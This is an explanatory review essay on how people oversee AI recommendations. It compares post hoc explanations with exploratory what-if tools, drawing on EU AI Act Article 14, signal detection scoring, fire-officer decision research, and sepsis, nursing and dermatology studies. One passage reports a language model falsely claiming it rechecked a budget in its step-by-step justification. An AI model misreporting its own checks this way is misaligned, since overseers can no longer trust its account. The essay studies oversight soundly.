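# Exploratory decision-space tools versus post hoc explanations for overseeing AI recommendations

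## What must an overseer of AI recommendations be able to do?

Many AI systems recommend an action, such as a treatment for a patient, a credit limit for a customer or a new heading for an aircraft, and leave the decision to a person. This person, the overseer, judges the system's recommendations and can accept, change or reject them. Designers can help the overseer in two ways. The system can explain each recommendation after making it, or it can let the overseer try other actions, goals and assumptions about how the world responds, and see what follows. Which approach supports better oversight depends a good deal on what oversight includes.

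*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight succeeds when harms are fewer and less severe. It can happen in real time, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, or systemically, as when a designer follows the system's performance over many cases and eventually retrains it.

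According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, an overseer needs four things: the power to change the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. Explanations and exploratory tools both mainly affect the overseer's knowledge. Sterz and colleagues say the overseer should know what the system is doing, which interventions are possible, what effects each would have and which of those effects are desirable. An explanation of why the system recommended something provides only a small part of this knowledge.

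### One gearbox and three jobs

Suppose an AI system monitors a wind turbine whose gearbox shows signs of wear. The operator can repair it now, which costs 4 units, or run it for another month. A failure would cost 20 units, and the system estimates the probability of failure within the month at 0.1. Running on therefore has an expected cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2. That is less than 4, so the system advises running on. (The sum stops at the end of the month. A gearbox that survives is still worn, and the repair bill may only have moved.)

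The recommendation depends on a policy, the dynamics and a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, here perhaps "run on as long as the expected cost of failure is below the cost of repair". The dynamics are how the world can change after each action, and with what probability. After a month of running, for example, the gearbox has failed with probability 0.1 and is still turning with probability 0.9. The reward is the number that scores outcomes and so defines the system's goal, here −4 for a repair, −20 for a failure and 0 for a month with neither. Any of the three can be wrong, and the operator sees the same recommendation, "run on", whichever it is.

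The most familiar job of an overseer is detecting a wrong recommendation. If the vibration sensor has come loose and the estimate of 0.1 depends on its readings, continuing to run the turbine may well be the more expensive choice, and the operator should reject the recommendation. As Benk and Miller (2026) point out in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, this takes two judgements that are easily confused: one about the task (is this gearbox likely to fail?) and one about the system (is its output sound?). A gearbox can also fail after a correct recommendation. If 0.1 is the correct probability, about one in ten such gearboxes will fail after the operator follows the advice, even though the advice was right every time. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by choosing tasks with a known answer, but a wind farm has no such answer, at least not for a single month.

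Finding a better option is a separate task. The system compared only "run on" and "repair". Perhaps the operator could also run the turbine at half load until the maintenance crew's next visit and lose only a little electricity. In that case, "run on" would be better than "repair" but still not the best option. An overseer who can only accept or reject the recommendation can't choose half load, because rejecting "run on" leads to the repair, which is worse by the system's own figures. This overseer lacks a view of the decision space, meaning the available courses of action and their plausible outcomes under different assumptions.

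An overseer must also be able to notice when the system is optimizing for the wrong goal. The reward in the example counts only two bills. If a failing gearbox can also injure a technician and the reward leaves that out, the system can calculate correctly and still keep making bad recommendations. Checking any one recommendation for calculation errors will not reveal the problem. The pattern is easier to see over many cases, so this job falls partly to whoever does the systemic oversight, though the person who handles individual cases may be the first to sense that something is wrong.

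Gaube and colleagues instead rank oversight by how much it demands: taking over when the system fails, then detecting errors, then a synergy in which person and system together do better than either alone. Finding better options is one way to reach that synergy, but it takes time that overseers may not have. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that grades student tests. Each had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers apiece, so anyone who read every answer had an average of under 15 seconds for each.

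### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery.

Providers must build such systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As the European Commission's *Article 14* entry in its online guide to the Act sets out, overseers must be in a position, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

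- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide against using the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop

Most of this concerns detecting problems and having the power to act on them. The article mentions interpretation tools but not comparing alternatives, although its general demand for "appropriate human-machine interface tools" could cover that. The system's goal is also relevant, because oversight must protect health, safety and fundamental rights. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, concludes that oversight clearly extends beyond errors of accuracy. It also raises the awkward question of whether an overseer at a company using hiring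 software must accept the provider's interpretation of fairness. If so, the overseer has little standing to object that the system is pursuing the wrong goal.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

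### Explanations and exploratory tools

A post hoc explanation is information, available only after a recommendation, about why the system made that one recommendation. Four kinds matter here.

Feature importance scores each input by how far it pushed the output up or down. For the gearbox, a bar chart might show that steady vibration did most to lower the failure estimate and that warm oil raised it a little. A contrastive explanation tells the overseer why the system recommended one action rather than another. It often does so by naming a change that would have flipped the result, a form researchers call a counterfactual. For example, if vibration had been a third higher, the system would have advised repair. An example-based explanation presents similar past cases, such as forty gearboxes with comparable readings, four of which failed within a month.

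The fourth kind is generated text, a written justification in ordinary language. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an audit in which other language models acted as the overseer. A user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and a modest bill. The assistant recommends one and explains step by step how it checked each requirement. In one version, it claims to have rechecked the budget, even though the restaurant is over budget. The paper calls such an account "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence", because it need not match anything the model did.

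Text explanations are the easiest to fake, but the other kinds can mislead too. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on when people follow AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that a correct recommendation can come with an incorrect explanation, and vice versa.

An exploratory tool is an interface that lets the overseer change an option, an assumption or a goal and see the consequences. For example, the wind-farm operator could replace "run on" with "run at half load" and see the new expected cost. A probe is a change to the policy, the dynamics or the reward made to see what happens.

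The main difference is who picks the question. All four kinds of explanation start from the recommendation and work backwards. A contrastive explanation comes closest to exploration because it describes a case that did not happen, but the system usually chooses the case. With an exploratory tool, the overseer chooses, and so has to think of a case worth trying. The boundary is not sharp, since an operator with a chat window could ask for an explanation of why the system advised against repair, then explore an alternative by asking what half load would cost.

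### Scoring the overseer

An overseer can err by accepting a wrong recommendation (over-reliance) or rejecting a right one (under-reliance). Researchers often report neither error, or combine both into a single figure for the accuracy of the final decision. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured accuracy.

Accuracy does not show whether a person relied on the system. A radiologist who would have seen the haemorrhage anyway gets the same score as one who copied the answer. So 20 of the 22 studies had participants answer alone first, then see the advice, then revise if they wished. Researchers can then count how often people switch from a wrong first answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a right first answer despite wrong advice. This measures reliance better than accuracy does, but someone who has already committed to an answer is in a somewhat different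 position from an overseer who sees the recommendation first.

Accuracy also mixes up how well people discriminate with how cautious they are. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use wherever people must tell two kinds of case apart on imperfect evidence, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Someone must first decide which outputs are wrong. If those labels come from the system's own reward, a system with the wrong goal will appear faultless. The theory also measures only detection, so an overseer gets no credit for finding a better option.

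Let a "hit" be flagging a wrong recommendation and a "false alarm" be flagging a right one. H is the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer flags, and F is the share of right ones. Then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve. Z(0.5) is 0, larger proportions give positive values, and smaller ones give negative values. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the overseer tells wrong recommendations from right ones. When d′ is 0, the overseer flags both at the same rate. The lower the criterion, c, the less evidence the overseer requires before flagging a recommendation.

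Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong. The overseer flags 14 of the 20 wrong ones and 16 of the 80 right ones, so H = 0.7 and F = 0.2. Since Z(0.7) is about 0.52 and Z(0.2) is about −0.84, d′ is about 1.37 and c is about 0.16. This overseer discriminates fairly well and leans slightly towards accepting. The overseer over-relies on the AI in the 6 of 20 cases where it is wrong but not flagged, and under-relies on it in the 16 of 80 cases where it is right but flagged.

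The accuracy is 14 + 64 = 78 per cent. An overseer who accepted everything without reading it would score 80. Two further overseers, B and C, make the point more sharply:

| Overseer | Wrong ones flagged (of 20) | Right ones flagged (of 80) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the case above) | 14 | 16 | 78% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| B | 11 | 8 | 83% | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 83% | 1.40 | 1.54 |

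B and C have the same accuracy and almost the same sensitivity, but B lets 9 wrong recommendations through, while C lets 16 through and raises 7 fewer false alarms. If a new interface made overseers like B perform like C, a study that measured only accuracy would find no effect.

Whether C is doing a bad job depends on what the errors cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing people's work with AI, gives *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) the standard formula for the best threshold. If correct decisions carry no bonus of their own, it reduces to

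β* = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

where β* is how many times likelier the evidence must be under a wrong recommendation than under a right one before flagging pays. With 80 right and 20 wrong and equal costs, β* is 4, so a good overseer should let quite a lot pass. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, β* falls to 1 and the best c is 0. On the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of the threshold equals c × d′, which makes it possible to work backwards. A's criterion suits someone for whom a miss costs about three times as much as a false alarm. C's makes sense only if a needless rejection costs about twice as much as a missed error, which is hard to believe of most settings that call for an overseer in the first place.

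When an overseer catches every error or none, Z becomes infinite, so researchers usually add a half to each count and one to each total. With few cases, this correction can make sensitivity appear where there is none. The overseer who flagged nothing would get a d′ of about 0.5, simply because there were 20 wrong recommendations and 80 right ones. The meaning of c also depends on what a study counts as "yes". Chen and colleagues count rejecting a wrong recommendation as a hit, so a lower c means that participants reject recommendations more readily. Benk and Miller count correctly spotting a theme in a word puzzle as a hit, so a lower c means that participants need less evidence to say a theme is present, whether or not the AI system had recommended that answer.

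## How do experts make sense of a situation?

Hit rates and false alarms measure how well an overseer separates wrong recommendations from right ones, but not how the overseer does it. The case for exploratory tools rests largely on studies of how experienced people think at work, and most of those people were not using AI. The studies come mainly from naturalistic decision making, a field whose researchers interview and observe professionals who make decisions under time pressure and with incomplete information.

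### One option at a time

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described at least one difficult incident. The interviewers went back over these incidents and found 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. At 127 of them, the officers recognised a familiar type of situation and took the action that went with it. They compared two or more options at fewer than 12 per cent of the decision points, although the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices.

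Gary Klein, the psychologist who led the study, turned this finding into the recognition-primed decision model. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe the steps roughly as follows:

1. The person recognises a pattern from past experience.
2. The pattern brings one plausible option to mind.
3. The person simulates that option mentally, to see whether it would work here.
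4. If it would, the person acts on it. If it has a flaw, the person adjusts it, or moves on to the next most plausible option and simulates that.

One officer arrived at a crashed car with an unconscious driver inside and doors that would not open. Firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutters, which were standard procedure. The officer noticed that the roof supports had snapped. He imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, including the angle of the lift and how to support the driver's back. He went through the sequence in his head at least twice in a few seconds, then ordered the rescue, which worked.

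In another rescue, a woman was hanging face down from a sign support on a highway overpass. In under a minute, the officer considered a harness and then a strap, rejected both because they attach from the front, and chose a ladder belt. But ladder belts are sized for firefighters in thick coats, so the woman slipped through hers and fell. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better. Testing one option at a time finds something acceptable quickly, but the search stops there. Part of an overseer's job is to find a better option than the one recommended, and this method does little to help with that.

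The basic pattern seems fairly solid. Kahneman and Klein cite later studies that found it in military command, system design and the management of offshore oil installations. The fire study has weaknesses, though. It relied on officers' memories, and 13 of the 32 incidents were more than a year old. The researchers did not formally check whether different coders would classify the same decision the same way. They also studied how officers decided without assessing whether the decisions were correct.

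One incident, a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, was outside anyone's experience. The officers there compared options or invented new ones at 12 of 22 decision points, compared with 17 of 134 in all the other incidents. They also had more time and worked in groups, so unfamiliarity may not be the only reason. Still, unfamiliar cases matter a great deal in oversight, because AI systems tend to give poor answers in situations their designers did not anticipate.

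### Frames and the data that test them

The recognition-primed model explains little about how people work out what kind of situation they are in. Klein and others later developed the data/frame theory to explain this process, which they call sensemaking. A frame is a working account of what is going on, such as a diagnosis, a story or a mental map. *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), describes sensemaking as a loop. One or two early observations bring a frame to mind. The frame then guides what else the person looks for and how they interpret it, and observations that do not fit put the frame in doubt.

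The person can elaborate the frame by adding detail to it, or question it by asking whether an odd observation shows that it is wrong. They can also preserve the frame by explaining the observation away, compare it with a rival frame, replace it, or search for a frame when none fits.

A fire officer in the 1988 study led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the heart of the fire, at the back. The water had little effect, and the house was very hot and strangely quiet, which did not fit a fire at the back. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement, which he had never suspected. He had abandoned his frame without having another to replace it. An overseer can likewise stop a system that is behaving oddly before anyone knows why.

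Officers also test frames by acting on them. At a plastics factory, one aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke and waited. If he had been hitting the heart of the fire, the smoke would have started turning white within a minute. It did not, so he concluded that the fire was further inside. An overseer can use a probe in the same way, by comparing the result with what they would expect if their frame were right.

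Preserving a frame is often sensible, since many odd readings mean nothing, but it is also how people fixate on one hypothesis. Sieck and colleagues call the arguments people use to dismiss contrary evidence "knowledge shields". For example, a wind-farm operator who has accepted advice to keep a turbine running might blame a new grinding noise on the cold weather.

Experience seems to help people ask questions, though the evidence that it prevents fixation is mixed. Sieck and colleagues gave 60 people a written scenario from Kosovo, in which the US military was withdrawing armed escorts from a bus that took Serbian students to college, and the number of riders had dropped from at least 60 a day to 10. Of the 17 participants with field experience in the relevant military speciality, 5 asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 3 of the other 43. Only three participants thought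 of the real reason, that the students' mothers had forbidden it, and experience made no difference. Participants had nobody to answer their questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether better questions would have led to better explanations.

### Exploring why an AI did something

*Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller, 2020) applies similar ideas to AI. It starts from abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for reasoning from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Logicians often write abduction as a single inference, in which a hypothesis is probably true if it would explain the facts better than any other. Hoffman and colleagues argue that Peirce meant a longer process, in which a person notices something surprising, thinks of possible explanations, judges how plausible each one is, settles on one for now,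 and keeps testing it against new cases.

Suppose the wind-farm operator hears grinding and is surprised that the system still advises keeping the turbine running. A sensor may have come loose and be reporting too little vibration, the system may underestimate how often grinding gearboxes fail, or the noise may be coming from somewhere else. If a repair costs 4 units and a failure costs 20, the advice should switch to repair once the probability of failure passes 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2. The operator enters the vibration level that a grinding gearbox would normally produce. If the estimated probability of failure rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the advice changes, the system can deal with grinding gearboxes and the sensor is worth checking. If the estimate hardly moves, the system's dynamics look wrong. The operator can then try the same change on other turbines.

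A contrastive explanation could have given the operator much the same information as this first probe, without any effort on their part. The advantage of the exploratory tool is that the operator can choose the next test based on the result of the last one.

Hoffman and colleagues go further, arguing that an explanation is an activity, usually an interactive one, rather than a statement or display. They criticise systems that "spoon feed" users with reasons for single outputs, since such reasons do not show how the system works or where it stops working well. They want tools that help users discover those limits and share what they find. Their paper is a theoretical argument and reports no experiment.

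### Person and machine as one unit

Cognitive systems engineering studies the person and the machine together. The field also produced ecological interface design, in which displays show the limits that any workable action must respect. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) advise researchers to measure the performance of the whole work system, not just that of the AI or the user. By that standard, helping the overseer understand the AI has little value unless the final decisions improve.

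The person and the automation can also affect each other. *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study* (Roth, Devorah Klein and Ernst, 2021) describes an experiment in which automation that raised many false alarms hurt overall performance more than automation that missed many problems. Frequent false alarms can make people slower to believe the next alarm, so a more sensitive alarm may make the person and the automation perform worse together.

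Roth and colleagues also recommend testing decision aids in realistic and difficult scenarios, including ones in which the early signs are misleading. This is probably the most useful advice in the literature for oversight, because most recommendations from a decent system are right, and an overseer with no tool handles those cases well by simply accepting the recommendation.

According to Mueller and colleagues, a machine that works in a team with people should signal its status and intentions, which a good explanation can help it do. They say it should also be directable and able to take part in negotiating goals. An explanation doesn't help with either of these, but a tool that lets the overseer change the reward helps somewhat.

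### From description to design

The recognition-primed model gives exploratory tools only partial support, because the fire officers looked for problems with a single option instead of browsing through alternatives. This favours a tool that runs a rollout, a simulated run of the policy from the present situation, so that the overseer can watch what the recommended action leads to, over a screen full of options and scores. The model also suggests a problem with AI advice in general. An overseer who sees the recommendation first may start mentally simulating the system's option before recognising the situation.

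In data/frame terms, an AI recommendation can act as an anchor, an early answer that pulls later judgements towards it. A post hoc explanation then supplies reasons for keeping the frame. An exploratory tool helps people question and compare frames, but an overseer who suspects nothing has no reason to open it. Explanations have an advantage here because they appear without the overseer requesting them. For example, a bar chart that attributes a low failure estimate to a sensor the operator knows is broken could prompt the operator to question the frame.

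Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) raise related worries in *Sensible AI*, drawing on Karl Weick's studies of sensemaking in organisations. They propose that people who have a plausible explanation do not look for an accurate one, and that seeing explanations before having time to reflect harms understanding. They did not test either claim. They also criticise what-if tools, imagining a doctor who can ask a diagnostic system what-if questions but still does not learn that the patient's other symptoms are fluctuating, or that the system had little training data on similar patients.

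The abduction account predicts the most benefit from exploration. If understanding comes from testing hypotheses, overseers who explore should get better at knowing where a system fails, and the benefit should grow over many cases. Explanations of single recommendations might help an overseer catch one error without preparing them any better for later ones.

All of these predictions assume that a tool designed to match how experts think will improve their decisions, but evidence of how experts think does not show this. Fire officers may skip comparisons because they have no time for them. Klein and colleagues themselves cite two earlier studies in which people trained in decision strategies performed better when they had enough time. A computer can lay out a comparison in seconds, so a tool that copied the officers' method might also copy a limitation.

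In the army research, Sieck and colleagues found that experts and novices mostly used the same sensemaking processes, and that experts differed mainly in having richer knowledge to apply them to. Their early work suggested that teaching novices to think like experts would gain little, since novices were already trying to. A tool that prompts an inexperienced overseer to question and compare may help little for the same reason.

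In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested one design idea from this tradition, which is to familiarise people with the situation before they see the AI's recommendation. In each of two phases, 90 online participants decided whether to land a spacecraft on Mars. Some first saw satellite positions, the weather and the entry angle, while a control group went straight to the proposed trajectory. Those who saw the context made better judgements both before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, and they were better at working out when the AI would fail.

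This gives some support to having overseers form their own frame first. However, the control group never saw the context, so the other participants may have benefited from the extra information rather than from getting it early. No one explored in the sense used here, either, since even the most active participants only answered multiple-choice questions and marked charts as good, bad or maybe.

### When an overseer's intuition deserves trust

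Researchers who study heuristics and biases are much more skeptical of experts. Kahneman helped found that tradition, and his joint paper with Klein recounts its main evidence. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every comparison. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from 11 personality-test scores, then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how they weighted the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably because the formulas applied the weights more consistently.

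Experts can be confident in their judgments and still be wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident.

If a formula outperforms an expert, the expert who overrules it on a hunch will often make the decision worse, and an exploratory tool may give the expert more chances to do so. The tool also lets users choose which questions to ask, and they are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. For example, an operator who distrusts the system can keep changing assumptions until it recommends repair, which it does at any failure probability above 0.2. Roth and colleagues suggest that decision aids counter such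 biases by showing alternative hypotheses and the evidence against each, an approach close to what researchers now call evaluative AI.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had a proper chance to learn its regularities through practice with feedback. Roth and colleagues give examples from the psychologist James Shanteau. Livestock judges and insurance analysts, who work with reliable cues and get feedback, tend to perform well, while clinical psychologists and personnel selectors, who lack these advantages, tend to do worse.

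Fire officers meet the conditions fairly well, at least for ordinary fires, where the colour of the smoke shows within a minute whether the water is hitting the right spot. Many people who oversee AI probably don't meet them. Recruitment, for example, is one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, and personnel selection is on Shanteau's list of difficult fields. A recruiter who follows advice to reject an applicant never finds out how that applicant would have done in the job.

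Even prompt feedback can mislead, because wrong advice often turns out well. If the true probability that a gearbox will fail within the month is 0.3, the operator should repair it, but advice to wait would still turn out well seven times in ten.

An overseer may also be an expert at the task but a beginner at judging the system. A radiologist learns from years of reading X-rays what a tumour looks like, but not when a particular AI system will miss one. Those misses may be rare, and a software update can change them. The participants in the Mars experiment could learn their AI's errors more easily, because in the second phase it was wrong in 40 per cent of cases, always under the same condition.

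An exploratory tool could supply some of the missing practice, since an operator can work through far more gearbox failures on a screen than will ever happen on the wind farm. But the feedback would come from the system's model of how gearboxes fail, and that model may be wrong.

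## Do explanations of single recommendations help people catch errors?

An explanation can help an overseer catch errors if the reasons given for bad advice tend to look worse than those given for good advice. It has to raise the overseer's sensitivity (d′), which is the ability to tell bad advice from good, and not merely shift the criterion, which is how readily the overseer rejects advice of either kind.

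Early experiments gave little sign that explanations help people catch errors. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best known. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations could leave trust unchanged and make joint decisions less accurate. Bansal and colleagues found that people accepted advice more often when it was explained, but their decisions were no more accurate.

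Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people were not thinking about the explanations at all. They tested cognitive forcing, designing interfaces so that people have to think before they accept advice. Some of their 199 online participants had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, some had to request it, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

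*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the broadest meta-analysis, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, and explanations made no reliable difference. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few of them used the fluent written explanations that language models now produce. Many also tested lay participants on small online tasks, so it is unclear whether professionals do better.

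### Doctors and unsafe sepsis advice

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can fall dangerously. Intensive-care doctors treat the low pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can kill, and nobody knows the best dose for a given patient.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated ward round in London with 38 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor saw six patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The doctor examined the patient and prescribed doses of both drugs for the next hour. A screen then showed the AI system's doses with four explanations, and the doctor prescribed again. Finally, the doctor said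 whether they would stop the system if it were about to give its own doses automatically.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves rather than using a real AI system. Each doctor saw six, two of which were unsafe because they called for an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both drugs. The researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on past data but that no one had tested it on new patients.

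The four explanations covered:

- how much better the system rated its own doses than the alternatives
- how it expected the patient's short-term risk of death to change with the dose
- the five patient measurements that had influenced it most
- the three past cases that had most influenced its training

The first two tell the doctor something about other options, although the researchers had chosen what to show.

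Doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 per cent for unsafe advice because it includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. If stopping unsafe advice counts as a hit and stopping safe advice as a false alarm, the pooled figures give a d′ of about 1.51 and a c of about −0.20. This means that, as a group, the doctors told unsafe advice from safe advice fairly well and leaned slightly towards stopping. Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable, since doctors disagree widely about sepsis doses even without AI.

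Doctors also asked for a second opinion more often after an unsafe recommendation, in 57 per cent of cases compared with 40 per cent before the recommendation. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, and only two doctors, both junior, went from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it.

None of this shows that the explanations helped. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) examined whether doctors used them, based on the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses had worked properly. It counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, and most of the difference came from fixations on the recommendation itself. An explanation drew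 about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

The doctors looked harder at unsafe advice, but there is no clear evidence that they turned to the explanations to work out what was wrong. They also didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more than they did for safe advice. They had just written down their own doses, and perhaps comparing those with the advice was enough to reveal the problem. An intensive-care doctor can recognize an extreme overdose without an explanation of the recommendation.

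The result is weaker evidence against explanations than it may appear. Looking still rose by a quarter, from 75 to 94, and 19 doctors are too few to rule out a real effect. Every doctor saw all four explanations at once, so the study can't separate their effects. No group went without explanations, so it also can't show whether the doctors would have stopped fewer unsafe doses without them.

How much doctors look at an explanation is also an imperfect measure of how much they use it. Doctors rated the past training cases as by far the least useful explanation, at 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. Yet they looked at that explanation the most of the four relative to its size on the screen, perhaps because it puzzled them. Across all four explanations, ratings of usefulness did not correlate with fixations, which is a reason for caution about studies that only ask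 people whether an explanation helped.

### Nurses and a misleading prediction

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who work in cognitive systems engineering, ran a larger experiment that did vary the explanation. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely. Each assessed ten cases, rating their concern about each from 0 to 10. A good overseer would rate patients heading for an emergency high and the rest low.

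All participants could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. On some cases they had no AI help. On others they also saw a predicted probability that the patient would soon need emergency care, notes marking the data relevant to the patient's condition, or both. The notes served as an explanation but did not always support the prediction.

Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent, even when the notes beside it contradicted it. The university does not define these percentages, so the direction of the effects matters more than their size. Rayo said the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away", and the notes had very little influence on how concerned participants were.

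Like the sepsis doctors, these participants saw a recommendation alongside the patient's data. But the doctors were experienced and had prescribed a dose before they saw the advice. Most of these participants were nursing undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether professionals would have been misled by the red bar. The errors also differed. An extreme overdose looks wrong immediately, but a nurse may take a high emergency score for a stable patient as a sign of a problem they missed.

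### Written explanations and who believes them

Language models can now generate a clear written justification for almost any recommendation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of explanation with older kinds. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

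In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI system was right about ten and wrong about two. All participants saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, some saw similar photographs, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images. The table shows how much the AI system's help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

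| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

All three kinds of explanation were associated with larger gains when the AI system was right and larger losses when it was wrong. Written explanations had the strongest effect in both cases. Their extra loss compared with the bare answer was only just statistically significant.

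Written explanations score best in the last column, but that result depends on how often the AI system is right. Compared with the bare answer, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the system was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the system is right, the two effects cancel when 4.8p = 6.5(1 − p), or p ≈ 0.58. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would raise average accuracy for any system that is right more than about 58 per cent of the time, even though they would make people worse at catching its errors.

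The explanations usually described only what was in the picture. In one case the AI system mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Someone with no medical training can see this in the photograph but can't tell from it that some harmless moles look like this too.

The second experiment tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, identifying many different skin conditions from photographs. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy, whatever the explanation. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' expertise, and the fact that medical students relied on the AI system more in the same task supports that interpretation. But without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so there were few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could have changed.

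Written explanations didn't make these doctors more accurate than the bare answer did. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with explanations and by 25.8 points with the answer alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did seem to help doctors judge how far to trust their own diagnoses. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could help an overseer who can pass doubtful cases to someone else.

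Xu and colleagues also varied the order. Half the participants made a diagnosis before seeing the AI system's, much as in one of the 2021 cognitive forcing designs, and half saw the AI system's first. The two groups' final diagnoses were equally accurate. But among doctors who read written explanations, seeing the AI system's diagnosis first raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the system was right. This measure is crude because each doctor saw only two or three wrong AI diagnoses and could easily have got all of those cases wrong without deferring to the system. Still, it suggests that the doctors' resistance depended partly on making their own diagnosis first.

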